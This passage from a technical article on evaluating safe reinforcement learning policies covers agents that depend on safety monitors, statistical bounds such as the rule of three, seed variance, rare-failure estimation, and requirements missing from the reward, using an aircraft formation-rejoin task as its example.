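| No monitor, no safety penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 | 144 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
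| Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Monitor, learning from corrected actions | 2% | 0% | 456 | 90 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes learn to depend on the monitor, depending partly on the random seed, and that this happens more often with PPO than with SAC. Penalizing interventions made dependence less likely. On the pendulum, most PPO agents did equally well with and without the monitor, but the group that learned from corrected actions failed after an average of 65 of 200 steps once the monitor was off.

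The agents in the first row never trained with a monitor, yet their success rate also fell sharply when the testers removed it. A fall in performance therefore does not prove that training with a monitor caused the dependence. These agents may never have learned the speed limits, because nothing in their reward encouraged them to obey them. The agents penalized for violations did learn the limits and hardly needed the monitor.

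Hamilton and colleagues consider training with that penalty and no monitor the most effective approach. If training has to be safe, they recommend a monitor with a penalty for interventions, and they found the explicit switching monitor best. PPO agents trained with it docked in 88% of 2D episodes when the monitor was on and 89% when it was off. With it off, they exceeded a speed limit for only about one step per episode.

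However, small differences between the monitors mean little, because the agents trained with a penalty and no monitor had success rates ranging from 68% to 93% when tested without a monitor, even though their training conditions were the same in all four 2D comparisons. The docking results for SAC provide little evidence about dependence, since SAC succeeded in at most about 11% of episodes under any set-up. The docking reward's designers had chosen its values with PPO in mind.

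*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with a method meant to make the monitor unnecessary after training. The method filters the policy's actions during training and adds a reward term that favours actions satisfying the barrier constraint. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world without a filter. This agrees with the docking results, in which agents that also had a safety term in the reward often managed without the monitor. However, removing the filter also removes its safety guarantee, and success on particular obstacles and stairs does not replace that guarantee.

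### Unfair comparisons in earlier work

Hamilton and colleagues ran their study partly because earlier results had not held up. When they tried to replicate published comparisons using the original code, they found three practices that favoured the new safe methods:

- The safe agents started from an easier range of conditions than the ordinary agents.
- The ordinary agents had to continue after failures such as crashes, and so had to learn what to do after a crash as well as the task itself.
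- Researchers tuned the settings of their own method but left the ordinary method at its defaults.

Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Many papers also reported only one training run, which lets researchers pick a good one.

### Reporting both scores

A score measured with the monitor on reflects the policy and monitor together. That is the right score if the two will always operate together, but policies with similar scores can still differ greatly. In the docking table, two groups of agents succeeded in 91% and 92% of episodes with the monitor on. The monitor intervened for less than one step per episode in the first group and for 137 steps in the second. With the monitor off, the first group succeeded in 93% of episodes and the second in 34%. A benchmark should therefore report results with the monitor on and off,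 and how often the monitor intervened.

Comparing success rates with the monitor on and off does not show whether an agent can stay safe without it. PPO agents trained with the explicit switching monitor and no penalty docked in 85% of 2D episodes with the monitor on and 83% with it off. With it off, however, they were over a speed limit for 155 of an average 230 steps and slowed down in time to dock.

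Testers should also count violations while the monitor is on. In the same set-up, the average return with the monitor was −22.5. The docking reward's penalties for things other than speeding cannot bring the return below about −3.3, so the agents must have exceeded a speed limit despite the monitor.

The intervention rate can overstate how often a policy would break a limit, because filters act early. When Hamilton and colleagues tested penalty-trained agents with the explicit filter in 2D docking, it changed their commands in 135 steps per episode, but without the filter the same agents exceeded a limit in only 1.2. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring the size and timing of corrections as well as their number, which would help distinguish a slight early adjustment from a last-second correction.

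### Constraints outside the monitor

The guarantee covers only the constraints engineers give the monitor. A monitor for the 150-foot rule will not stop the wingman from flying through the lead's jet wash. In their hazard analysis, Hobbs and colleagues assign collisions and the test range boundary to the monitor and leave jet wash to training. A designer who forgets a requirement when writing the reward can also forget it when writing the monitor.

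Adding constraints can create conflicts. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, a system that handles the most urgent danger first may pull up and cross the boundary. The monitor's own actions can also be dangerous. For the F-16 system, the developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and required that the automatic recovery never start during aerial refuelling.

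## How much do test episodes establish?

Existing proofs cover short flights by small networks, and a monitor enforces only the constraints that engineers give it. For most requirements, the main evidence is therefore a batch of simulated flights. No number of flights can prove that a policy never comes within 150 feet of the lead, because it might do so on the next one. But if no flight in the batch breaks the rule, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often the policy breaks it.

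### The rule of three

Suppose the policy breaks the rule on a share $p$ of flights, independently from one flight to the next. The probability of $n$ clean flights in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A tester can rule out every $p$ for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining value satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

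| Flights, all clean | Upper limit on the violation rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

After 128 clean flights, the number of test episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use, a policy could still break the rule on as many as one flight in 43, at 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were above that limit, 128 clean flights would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the policy is safe.

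If some flights break the rule, the tester finds the violation rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few violations. This rate is called the Clopper–Pearson bound. One violation in 128 flights raises it to 3.7%, from 2.3% with no violations. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the bound as a safe default for yes-or-no outcomes because it is valid for any number of episodes. The more familiar margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is zero when the observed rate $\hat p$ is zero, so ten clean flights would appear to prove perfect safety.

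Three million ten-minute flights are feasible in a fast simulator, and would take roughly two months at the speed of the formation experiment by Strand and colleagues. Collecting enough real flights is much harder. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the mid-air collision rate for passenger and cargo jets at about one per 650 million flight hours. Establishing that rate from a record with no collisions would take about two billion flight hours, or 26 years of flying by the world's whole jet fleet.

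### When the limit does not apply

The calculation assumes the policy is fixed before the test. Suppose a designer has 20 policies that each break the rule on 4% of flights. Any one of them has a 1.7% chance of completing 100 clean flights, but there is a 29% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the designer keeps that one and reports a limit of 3%, the limit is too low. The designer should test the chosen policy again on new flights.

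The flights must also be independent. In a simulator without randomness, flying eight times from each of 16 randomly chosen starting positions produces only 16 different flights. If none of them violates the specification, the upper limit on the violation rate is 17%, not the 2.3% that 128 independent flights would give.

Finally, the test flights must come from the same distribution of starting states and disturbances as the flights in actual use. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter by testing 12 policies on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise level. An episode failed if the agent did not complete the task or had a total cost above 100. A policy passed if the upper limit on its failure rate was at most 5%.

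Only two policies passed without noise. One, trained with a Lagrange multiplier to steer a simple robot to a goal, failed in 2.9% of 10,000 episodes, with an upper limit of 3.3%. It failed in 68% when the researchers added random errors to both the sensor readings and the commands, scaled to 10% of each variable's range. Errors in the commands alone left the rate at 3.0%, so the sensor errors caused most of the increase. That 65-point rise was far larger than the statistical uncertainty in the original test, which was less than half a percentage point.

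The definition of failure matters too. The other policy that passed controls a four-legged "ant" under a speed limit, and its cost never exceeded 100. This gave an upper limit of 0.04% on the share of episodes with a cost above 100. The violation rate could be higher, since an episode with a cost of 100 still counts as safe.

Engineers can use real flights to check the simulator. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa, a new collision avoidance system, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their models. The developers chose the encounters by hand, so the rule of three does not apply to these flights.

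Researchers have also tried to include the gap between model and reality in the guarantee. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between the simulator and the real system with a stated confidence. In *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) record the largest error a learned model of the system's motion makes in each of $N$ calibration runs. They sort these errors and use the one at position $(1-\delta)(N+1)$, rounded up, as a safety margin for the controller.

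With 19 runs and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is the largest of the 19 errors. If a new run is statistically interchangeable with the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it exceeds the margin at most one time in 20. The controller then keeps the system safe for a fixed length of time with probability at least 95%.

This takes far fewer runs than the 59 clean flights the earlier formula requires for a limit of 5%, but the guarantee is weaker. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a margin that fails more than 5% of the time. Very small failure probabilities also still require many runs. For a failure probability of $\delta$, the method needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ runs, which is 999,999 for one in a million. Hsu and Tsukamoto tested the method on four simulated control problems.

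### Episodes and training seeds

A training seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines the network's initial weights and the chance events during training. The same method can produce very different policies from different seeds. For example, about half of Strand and colleagues' training runs failed to produce a working agent. Test episodes of a single policy don't measure this variation.

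If a tester trains $S$ policies and flies each one $n$ times, the variance of the overall average is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S\,n},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between policies and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ is the standard deviation between flights of one policy. More episodes reduce only the second term. Suppose the two standard deviations are 10 and 40 percentage points. One policy with 10,000 flights gives a standard error of 10 points. Ten policies with 128 flights each give 3.4 points, with about an eighth as many flights.

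Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, estimated these terms, and another for differences between maps, from 60 training runs on a small grid world. About ten seeds per method were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would have required about a hundred seeds per method. Chance in the test episodes accounted for 76% of the variation in this verdict, because a small change in the measured success rate could move an agent across the threshold.

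Smaller differences need many more seeds. The standard formula for the number of seeds per method is

$$S = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, arrives at 16 seeds for a 5-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain, figures that imply a $\sigma$ of about 5 points. Few researchers train that many. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 44 paid too little attention to variation between training runs. It recommends at least five.

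The rule of three also applies to training seeds. If ten out of ten training runs produce a safe policy, up to 26% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. With 50 successes out of 50, the upper limit is still about 7%, by the slightly different calculation in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026).

Differences between training seeds matter mainly to people who compare training methods or plan to retrain the policy, because each training run can produce a network that behaves differently. For someone who will only ever fly one particular network, the relevant evidence is that network's own test flights.

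### Bad runs behind a good average

A high average return can hide starting states from which a policy fails completely. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for such states in two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They trained a large network for each task with TD3, a standard algorithm, and fitted smaller networks and short formulas to imitate it. They also tested a pendulum formula from an earlier paper.

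For each controller, an evolutionary search tried many starting states and repeatedly altered the ones that led to the worst runs, looking for even worse runs. When a bad run seemed to settle into a loop, a program tried to prove that the loop existed. The program tracked every rounding error, so a proven loop could not be a numerical artifact.

The table shows the pendulum results in the simulator used for training. The reward is close to zero once the pendulum stands upright, so the longer runs in the last column should lower a good controller's total reward only slightly.

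| Controller | Average return (100 episodes of 200 steps) | Worst run found (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | −149 | −426 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −927 |
| Formula from the earlier paper | −150 | −874 |
| New formulas | −165 and −207 | −9,870 |

The last figure is $-\pi^2$ for each of 1,000 steps, the reward for a pendulum hanging motionless, so the controller apparently never swung it up. A test of 100 episodes could easily miss this failure. If one start in 200 led to it, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 100 episodes included such a start. A failed run of 200 steps has a return of about −1,970, so failures at that rate would lower the average for the better of the two new formulas by only 9 points, less than its standard error of 11.

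Small changes to the simulator exposed further failures. A simulator calculates motion in short time steps, and several update rules approximate the same physics. With a different rule, the average return of the earlier paper's formula fell from −150 to −703, while the large network's hardly changed. Cyranka and colleagues proved that under the new rule, the formula can keep the pendulum swinging forever without settling upright. One of their own formulas can do the same even in the original simulator.

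The large networks were more robust but could still perform badly. On the cart task, halving the time step and changing the update rule barely affected the large network's average performance, yet the search found a run in which its total penalty reached 396,000. The penalty includes the cart's speed, and the search ignored the rule that normally ends an episode when the cart leaves its track. The researchers could not prove the size of the large network's penalties. The loops they did prove were mild, with the pole staying nearly upright.

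These results show that bad runs exist, but not how common they are. Cyranka and colleagues do not report what share of starting states leads to one, so nobody can calculate a violation rate from their search.

### Finding rare failures with fewer runs

Importance sampling can estimate a small failure probability without millions of flights. The tester makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. If $P(\tau)$ is the probability of run $\tau$ in normal use and $Q(\tau)$ its probability in the altered simulator, the estimate from $N$ runs is

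$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(\tau_i)}{Q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau_i \text{ breaks the rule}],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the lead swerves towards the wingman on one flight in 10,000, and the tester makes it swerve on half of the test flights. Each flight with a swerve has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. If 100 of 1,000 test flights break the rule, all after a swerve, the estimated violation rate is $100 \times 0.0002/1{,}000$, or one in 50,000. Ordinary testing would need about 50,000 flights to see one violation.

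The hard part is choosing which events to make more common. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to choose which disturbances to apply in each state. One test used an aircraft collision avoidance system that fails in about 2.2 of every 100,000 encounters. In 50,000 ordinary simulations, a tester would expect about one failure and would see none about a third of the time. Estimates from ordinary simulation had an average error of 54% of the true value. The learned method reduced the error to 18% with the same number of simulations. Ordinary testing would need about 900,000 simulations to be that accurate.

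A poor choice of disturbances can make a system look far safer than it is. An older importance sampling method in the same comparison underestimated the failure probability by 91% on average. In the swerve example, a single violation without a swerve would have a weight of almost 2 and raise the estimate a hundredfold, so a test that misses this kind of failure gives an estimate that is too low. The estimate also depends on $P$. If lead aircraft swerve ten times as often as the tester assumes, the true violation rate is about ten times the estimate.

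If simulations are slow, a tester can fit a fast statistical model to a few of them and apply importance sampling to that model, as in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023).

Adaptive stress testing searches for a likely example of failure rather than estimating the probability of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa. A search algorithm controls the random events in the simulator, such as how the pilots fly before they receive a warning. It earns reward for bringing two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and loses reward for unlikely events, so it favours plausible failures.

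The search found such a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The algorithm chose the random events to cause a near collision, so the 18% is not a failure probability. In about six million random encounters from the same traffic model, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of 0.017%, roughly a thousand times lower. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so they are not known to be safe.

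The examples still help engineers because they show how a failure happens. In several cases, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so following the advice brought them closer together. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three followed the same climb rate without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

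## Does a policy trained for one requirement meet another?

Test flights give a violation rate only for the requirements that the tester checks. For any other requirement, the only evidence may be the policy's high return. Some people take a high return as a sign of good flying in general, while those who withhold requirements from training say it reflects only what the reward measures. Who is right depends on how high a return a flight can earn while breaking the requirement.

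### From return to violations

Suppose no flight can earn more than $M$, and no flight that breaks the requirement can earn more than $V$, which is lower. If a share $p$ of flights break it, the average return $J$ satisfies

$$J \leq (1-p)M + pV, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \leq \frac{M-J}{M-V}.$$

With $M=1$, $V=-1$ and $J=0.9$, at most 5% of flights can break the requirement. In an earlier example, where a successful rejoin had a return of 100 and a collision had a return of −900, an average return of 90 means that at most 1% of flights can end in a collision.

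The bound weakens as $V$ approaches $M$. With $M=1$ and $J=0.9$, the bound is 20% for $V=0.5$ and 100% for $V=0.9$. $V$ has to be the highest return of any violating flight, which may be far above the return of a typical violating flight. For example, a wingman that circles through the rejoin region before hitting the lead gets a higher return than one that hits it straight away.

Discounting also raises $V$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a penalty of 1 at step 300 lowers the return by only 0.05, so a violating flight can have a return close to 0. An average discounted return of 0.9 then allows a violation rate of 10% instead of 5%. A tester can avoid this by adding up the recorded rewards without discounting.

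If the reward ignores the requirement, $V$ can equal $M$, and the return puts no limit on violations. For example, a rule might require the wingman to avoid the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind it, by staying at least 50 feet from the path the lead has flown in the last minute. The lead flies straight, and the rejoin region is behind it and 500 feet to its right. Two wingmen start at the same point directly behind the region, heading away from it, so they have to turn round. One turns towards the lead's path and crosses it. The other flies the mirror image of this route and stays clear.

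The two wingmen are equally far from the region at every step. They enter it at the same moment and finish at the same time, so every reward term described earlier is the same for both. If one route is optimal from that starting point, so is the other. Training could produce either route, and we could not tell which from the return.

A high return can even be evidence of violations. If no flight that obeys the requirement can earn more than $W$, the same reasoning gives

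$$p \geq \frac{J-W}{M-W}.$$

Suppose the whole rejoin region lies directly behind the lead, within 50 feet of its path. A wingman then cannot rejoin without entering the jet wash. If a successful flight earns 100 and a flight that obeys the rule against entering the jet wash earns at most 0, a policy with an average return of 90 breaks that rule on at least 90% of its flights.

### What a real flight test would require

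The jet-wash rule comes from Hobbs and colleagues' hazard analysis of a proposed flight test called "Have Leash". In the test, a neural network would fly a modified F-16 or a Learjet into formation with a piloted lead aircraft, while a safety pilot on board the trailing aircraft stood ready to take over. The analysis starts from losses such as an injury, a damaged aircraft or a failed mission, and works back to six hazards that could cause them. Five concern how the aircraft flies, and the sixth is losing the test data.

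The analysis also lists four "soft" constraints, which are desirable but which the monitor does not enforce. The table compares the main requirements with the reward for the 2D rejoin task.

| Requirement | What the wingman must do | Place in the rejoin reward |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rejoin | Stay near the rejoin point for a minimum time | Implied by the success bonus |
| Separation | Keep a minimum distance from the lead | Traded off, if the minimum equals the collision radius |
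| Geofence | Stay inside the test range | Absent |
| No aggressive manoeuvres | Stay within the limits of the pilot and airframe | Absent |
| Tail-to-nose separation | Within 500 ft of the lead, keep its nose at least 50 ft behind the lead's tail | Absent |
| Altitude | Within 500 ft, stay at or below the lead | Absent, and the 2D task has no altitude |
| Smooth closure | Between 100 and 300 ft, close at less than 10 ft per second | Absent |
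| Jet wash | Stay 50 ft clear of the lead's path over the last 60 seconds | Absent |

The distance limit in the rejoin task moves with the lead, so it does not replace a geofence. A wingman could stay close to the lead and still leave the test range during its approach.

Whether the task conflicts with tail-to-nose separation depends on where the designer puts the region. Hobbs and colleagues measure from a reference point 25 feet behind the wingman's nose. If the lead's reference point is also 25 feet from its tail, a wingman 300 feet away must be within about 70 degrees of straight behind the lead to comply. Placing the region level with the lead's wings at that distance would reward the wingman for breaking the rule.

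The reward discourages smooth closure if the region is less than 300 feet from the lead. Closing from 300 feet to 200 takes at least 10 seconds under the rule but only 2 seconds at 50 feet per second. A wingman that follows the rule loses more reward to the elapsed-time penalty and starts earning the reward for time in the region later.

This rule also shows why a tester needs an exact formula. The text limits how fast the wingman closes on the lead, but the accompanying formula gives the relative speed of the two aircraft and omits the limit. A wingman that circles the lead at a constant distance has a high relative speed but a closing speed of zero, so it would pass a limit on closing speed and could fail one on relative speed.

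For several of these constraints, risk grows with the time spent breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues note that crossing the jet wash quickly may be harmless in some aircraft, while staying in it can cause wear or loss of control. A tester should therefore report the time spent in the jet wash as well as the share of flights that enter it.

The planned test would use the soft constraints in training, so a good score on them would show that this training had worked. The same constraints are specifications withheld from training if a policy is trained on the benchmark's reward alone.

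### When the requirement changes after training

If a policy does not receive the requirement as an input, changing the requirement cannot change how the policy flies. A tester can therefore score recordings of earlier flights against a new requirement without new flights.

Tomilin and colleagues' published results for CRAX allow a simple version of this test. PPOLag, the method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, trained with a cost budget of 25 and met it in 23 of 24 cases. The same policies would have met a budget of 15 in only 11 cases. Both budgets limit the same unsafe events, but the agents had learned to use most of the budget of 25.

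Tomilin and colleagues also ran PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted reliably to each. Tightening the budget by 10 lowered the return by much more than loosening it by 10 raised it. PPOLag uses the budget during training and produces a different policy for each one, so this experiment does not test whether a policy trained for one budget meets another.

At the first difficulty level, plain PPO happened to stay within the budget in Walker Pathway, but its average cost was 1,153 in Humanoid Velocity, where the reward for moving forward directly conflicts with the speed limit.

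In a separate CRAX experiment, Tomilin and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn the constraint later. They trained plain PPO on the hardest level for half of the steps, then used its network as the starting point for safe methods, which trained for the other half. In Walker Pathway, this worked better than training with the constraint from the start, which had made the agents too cautious. It did not improve results in Point Goal or Humanoid Height. In Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS was over budget after the transfer.

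One possible explanation is how far the first policy was from meeting the constraint. In the main experiments at this level, plain PPO had a cost of 37 in Walker Pathway, compared with 54 to 193 in the other three tasks. Four tasks are too few to confirm the pattern.

### Policies that receive the requirement as an input

A designer who expects requirements to change can train one policy on many of them and include the current one in its input. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* adds a list of numbers to the policy's usual observations. These numbers set the starting state, how the system moves and the states to avoid.

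No policy can stay safe in some settings, such as when a car approaches another too fast on ice, so training on the worst case would be pointless. The method instead keeps a record of settings in which some policy has stayed safe. It trains on the recorded settings that the current policy handles badly, and on settings where no policy has yet stayed safe. In the difficult settings, its policy stayed safe in over 50% more cases than that of the best earlier method. The tests included a fixed-wing aircraft simulator. The policy still trains on avoiding unsafe states throughout, so the result covers only new requirements of a kind it has already trained on.

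A temporal-logic formula allows a wider range of requirements. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train a policy that can follow formulas it has never seen. It could, for instance, receive "avoid the jet wash until you reach the region", or

$$\neg(\text{jet wash})\ \mathsf{U}\ (\text{in region}),$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The method works as follows:

1. In training, the agent receives random sequences of places to reach and places to avoid. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for entering a forbidden place, and either event ends the episode.
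2. At test time, a program turns the new formula into an automaton, a small diagram that records what the agent has done and what remains.
3. The program lists the sequences that would satisfy the formula, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value.

Jackermeier and Abate tested 16 complex formulas in a grid of letters, an arena of coloured zones and a flat world with overlapping regions. Success rates ranged from 86% to 100%. They did not report how many failures were violations and how many were unfinished runs.

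*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) reports the two separately. Its method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the next place to reach and the places to avoid on the way. It treats avoidance as a constraint with a separate multiplier for each state, instead of relying on a penalty of −1. Each row of the table averages results over four formulas, with 500 test runs per formula.

| Formulas | DeepLTL: success | DeepLTL: violations | GenZ-LTL: success | GenZ-LTL: violations |
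|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, from the DeepLTL paper | 87% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Letter grid, more complex | 76% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| Coloured zones, from the DeepLTL paper | 91% | 4% | 99% | 1% |
| Coloured zones, more complex | 87% | 3% | 98% | 1% |

Guo and colleagues attribute DeepLTL's lower success on complex formulas to sequences longer than those it trained on. GenZ-LTL avoids this problem by handling one step at a time, but it can therefore miss solutions that require planning ahead.

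DeepLTL scored lower on the letter grid here than in its own paper, where it succeeded at least 97% of the time on every grid formula. The difference may arise because Guo and colleagues removed the randomness from each policy's choice of action. Such a policy can get stuck repeating the same moves, and most of the failures on the grid were runs that neither succeeded nor broke a rule.

We can also use these figures to check the upper bound on the violation rate calculated from average return. On its worst formula in the coloured zones, DeepLTL succeeded in 78% of runs, broke a rule in 12% and did neither in 10%. Scoring these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0 gives an average return of 0.66, so the bound is $(1-0.66)/2 = 17\%$. This is 5 percentage points above the true rate of 12%, a gap equal to half the share of unfinished runs.

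Violations were much more common on tasks that never end. In one, the robot had to keep visiting certain zones while always avoiding another. DeepLTL broke the rule in 39% of runs and GenZ-LTL in 7%. These runs lasted ten times as long as training episodes. If the risk is constant over time, 39% over ten episode lengths corresponds to about 5% over one, since $1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. That is close to DeepLTL's 4% on the shorter tasks, although those runs ended as soon as the agent succeeded. DeepLTL's higher rate on the endless task may come mostly from the longer runs rather than the unfamiliar formula.

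A trained policy can handle a new formula more easily than a new kind of hazard. The test formulas combine letters and colours that the agents had already encountered in training. GenZ-LTL also simplifies its observations by treating any forbidden colour as another obstacle, which assumes that the robot senses every colour in the same way. A wingman trained on formulas about distance could not follow one about jet wash without some way to detect jet wash. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on unseen formulas, but it lists as a limitation that its method, like its predecessors, needs a function that correctly reports which conditions hold at each moment.

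A policy can also take cost budgets as inputs. *CORMA* (2026) tests policies on combinations of several budgets that were missing from training, but only slightly outside the training range. On these combinations, one earlier method kept its return high but could not reliably meet all the constraints at once.

### Inferring a requirement that nobody wrote down

An agent may also learn a missing requirement from examples or human judgements. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) hides the true constraint from the learner and uses it only for evaluation. On five tasks, policies trained on the inferred constraint broke the true one 35% to 97% less often than policies from an earlier method. This is a fair test of a withheld requirement because the learner has some evidence about what people want.

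A constraint inferred from human preferences can rank runs correctly and still permit too much harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies agents that learn costs from people's comparisons between pairs of runs. A common model learns which run is worse, but not reliably how much worse. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200, for an average of 29. A model that assigns 60 to the bad run and the correct cost to the others ranks all ten correctly but estimates the average at 15. With a budget of 25, the policy would pass even though its true average is over the limit. Li and colleagues reduce this error by raising the estimated costs of unsafe runs.

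### When the conditions change instead

Wind, sensor noise or a new type of obstacle can change how a policy flies even if the requirement stays the same. The tester then needs new flights, because the old recordings come from the old conditions.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, tested a drone that had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. Its success rate was 100% in the original conditions, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After they added wind to the training, success in heavy wind rose to 95%. They do not give the number of flights, so the uncertainty in these rates is unknown. The drone was trained to keep its distance, so its failures in wind are not evidence about requirements missing from the reward. A policy that copes well with wind may still violate such a requirement, for example by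 flying through jet wash.

Guarantees about transfer often concern conditions as well. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a policy trained on a simplified model will stay safe in the full system for a fixed time. Designers can allow for the difference between the model and the full system by training with a stricter constraint.

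*SafeAdapt* (2026) finds a range of network weights that keep a policy safe on its original task, then lets the policy learn a new task only within that range. The guarantee covers only the original safety requirement in the original task, so a jet-wash rule added later would need its own check.

### A test protocol for the rejoin task

A tester could find out which requirements a trained wingman meets as follows:

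1. Fix the policy. Save the network's weights and the configuration file, and record whether a monitor is active.
2. Write down every requirement as a formula, with its distances, time limits and permitted violation rate, before looking at any of the policy's flights. Choose the starting positions, wind and flight length at the same time.
3. Check that each requirement is possible. In a simulator without randomness, one flight that completes the rejoin and obeys the rule proves this for its starting position, whoever or whatever flew it. A failed attempt proves nothing, because a better controller might succeed.
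4. Sort the requirements into implied, traded off and absent. Work out $M$ and $V$ for each, and check when episodes end as well as the listed reward terms.
5. Fly the policy from independent random starting positions, and continue each flight beyond the point where training would have stopped.
6. Fly a baseline policy from the same positions, such as a simple controller that steers straight for the region.
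7. For each requirement, report both policies' violation rates with confidence intervals, along with the time spent in violation and the rate of successful rejoins.

The baseline shows how much of a good score comes from the geometry of the task. Suppose the trained policy enters the jet wash on 120 of 1,000 flights and the simple controller enters it on 300. The 95% intervals are about 10% to 14% and 27% to 33%, so the trained policy is clearly better on this requirement. If both had entered it on 120 flights, we would have no evidence that training had helped. The comparison is fair only if both policies usually complete the rejoin.

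Testing several requirements makes a misleading result more likely. With six separate 95% limits, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 30%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the tester can set each limit so that its own chance of being wrong is 0.83%. The upper limit after $n$ clean flights is then about $4.8/n$ instead of $3/n$, or 0.48% after 1,000 flights.

Some of the flights could use a real wingman. Hobbs and colleagues plan to begin with a simulated lead aircraft, whose position the test aircraft receives by data link, so the wingman can make a dangerous approach without another aircraft nearby.

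One violation would refute the claim that the policy never breaks a rule. If the lower end of the interval for the violation rate is above the permitted rate, the test refutes the claim that the policy is safe enough. A policy that earns a nearly perfect return but often enters the jet wash would show that a high return is not sufficient evidence of safety.

A good test result supports only the conclusion that this policy breaks this requirement at no more than a certain rate, in flights of the tested length and under the tested conditions. If the reward did not include the requirement, another training run could produce a policy that breaks it.

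A policy that meets every listed requirement missing from its training reward may still fail others. If the tester had drawn six requirements at random from all those that matter, and the policy met all six, it could still fail up to 39% of the rest at 95% confidence. Real lists contain only the requirements that somebody thought of, so they are not random samples.
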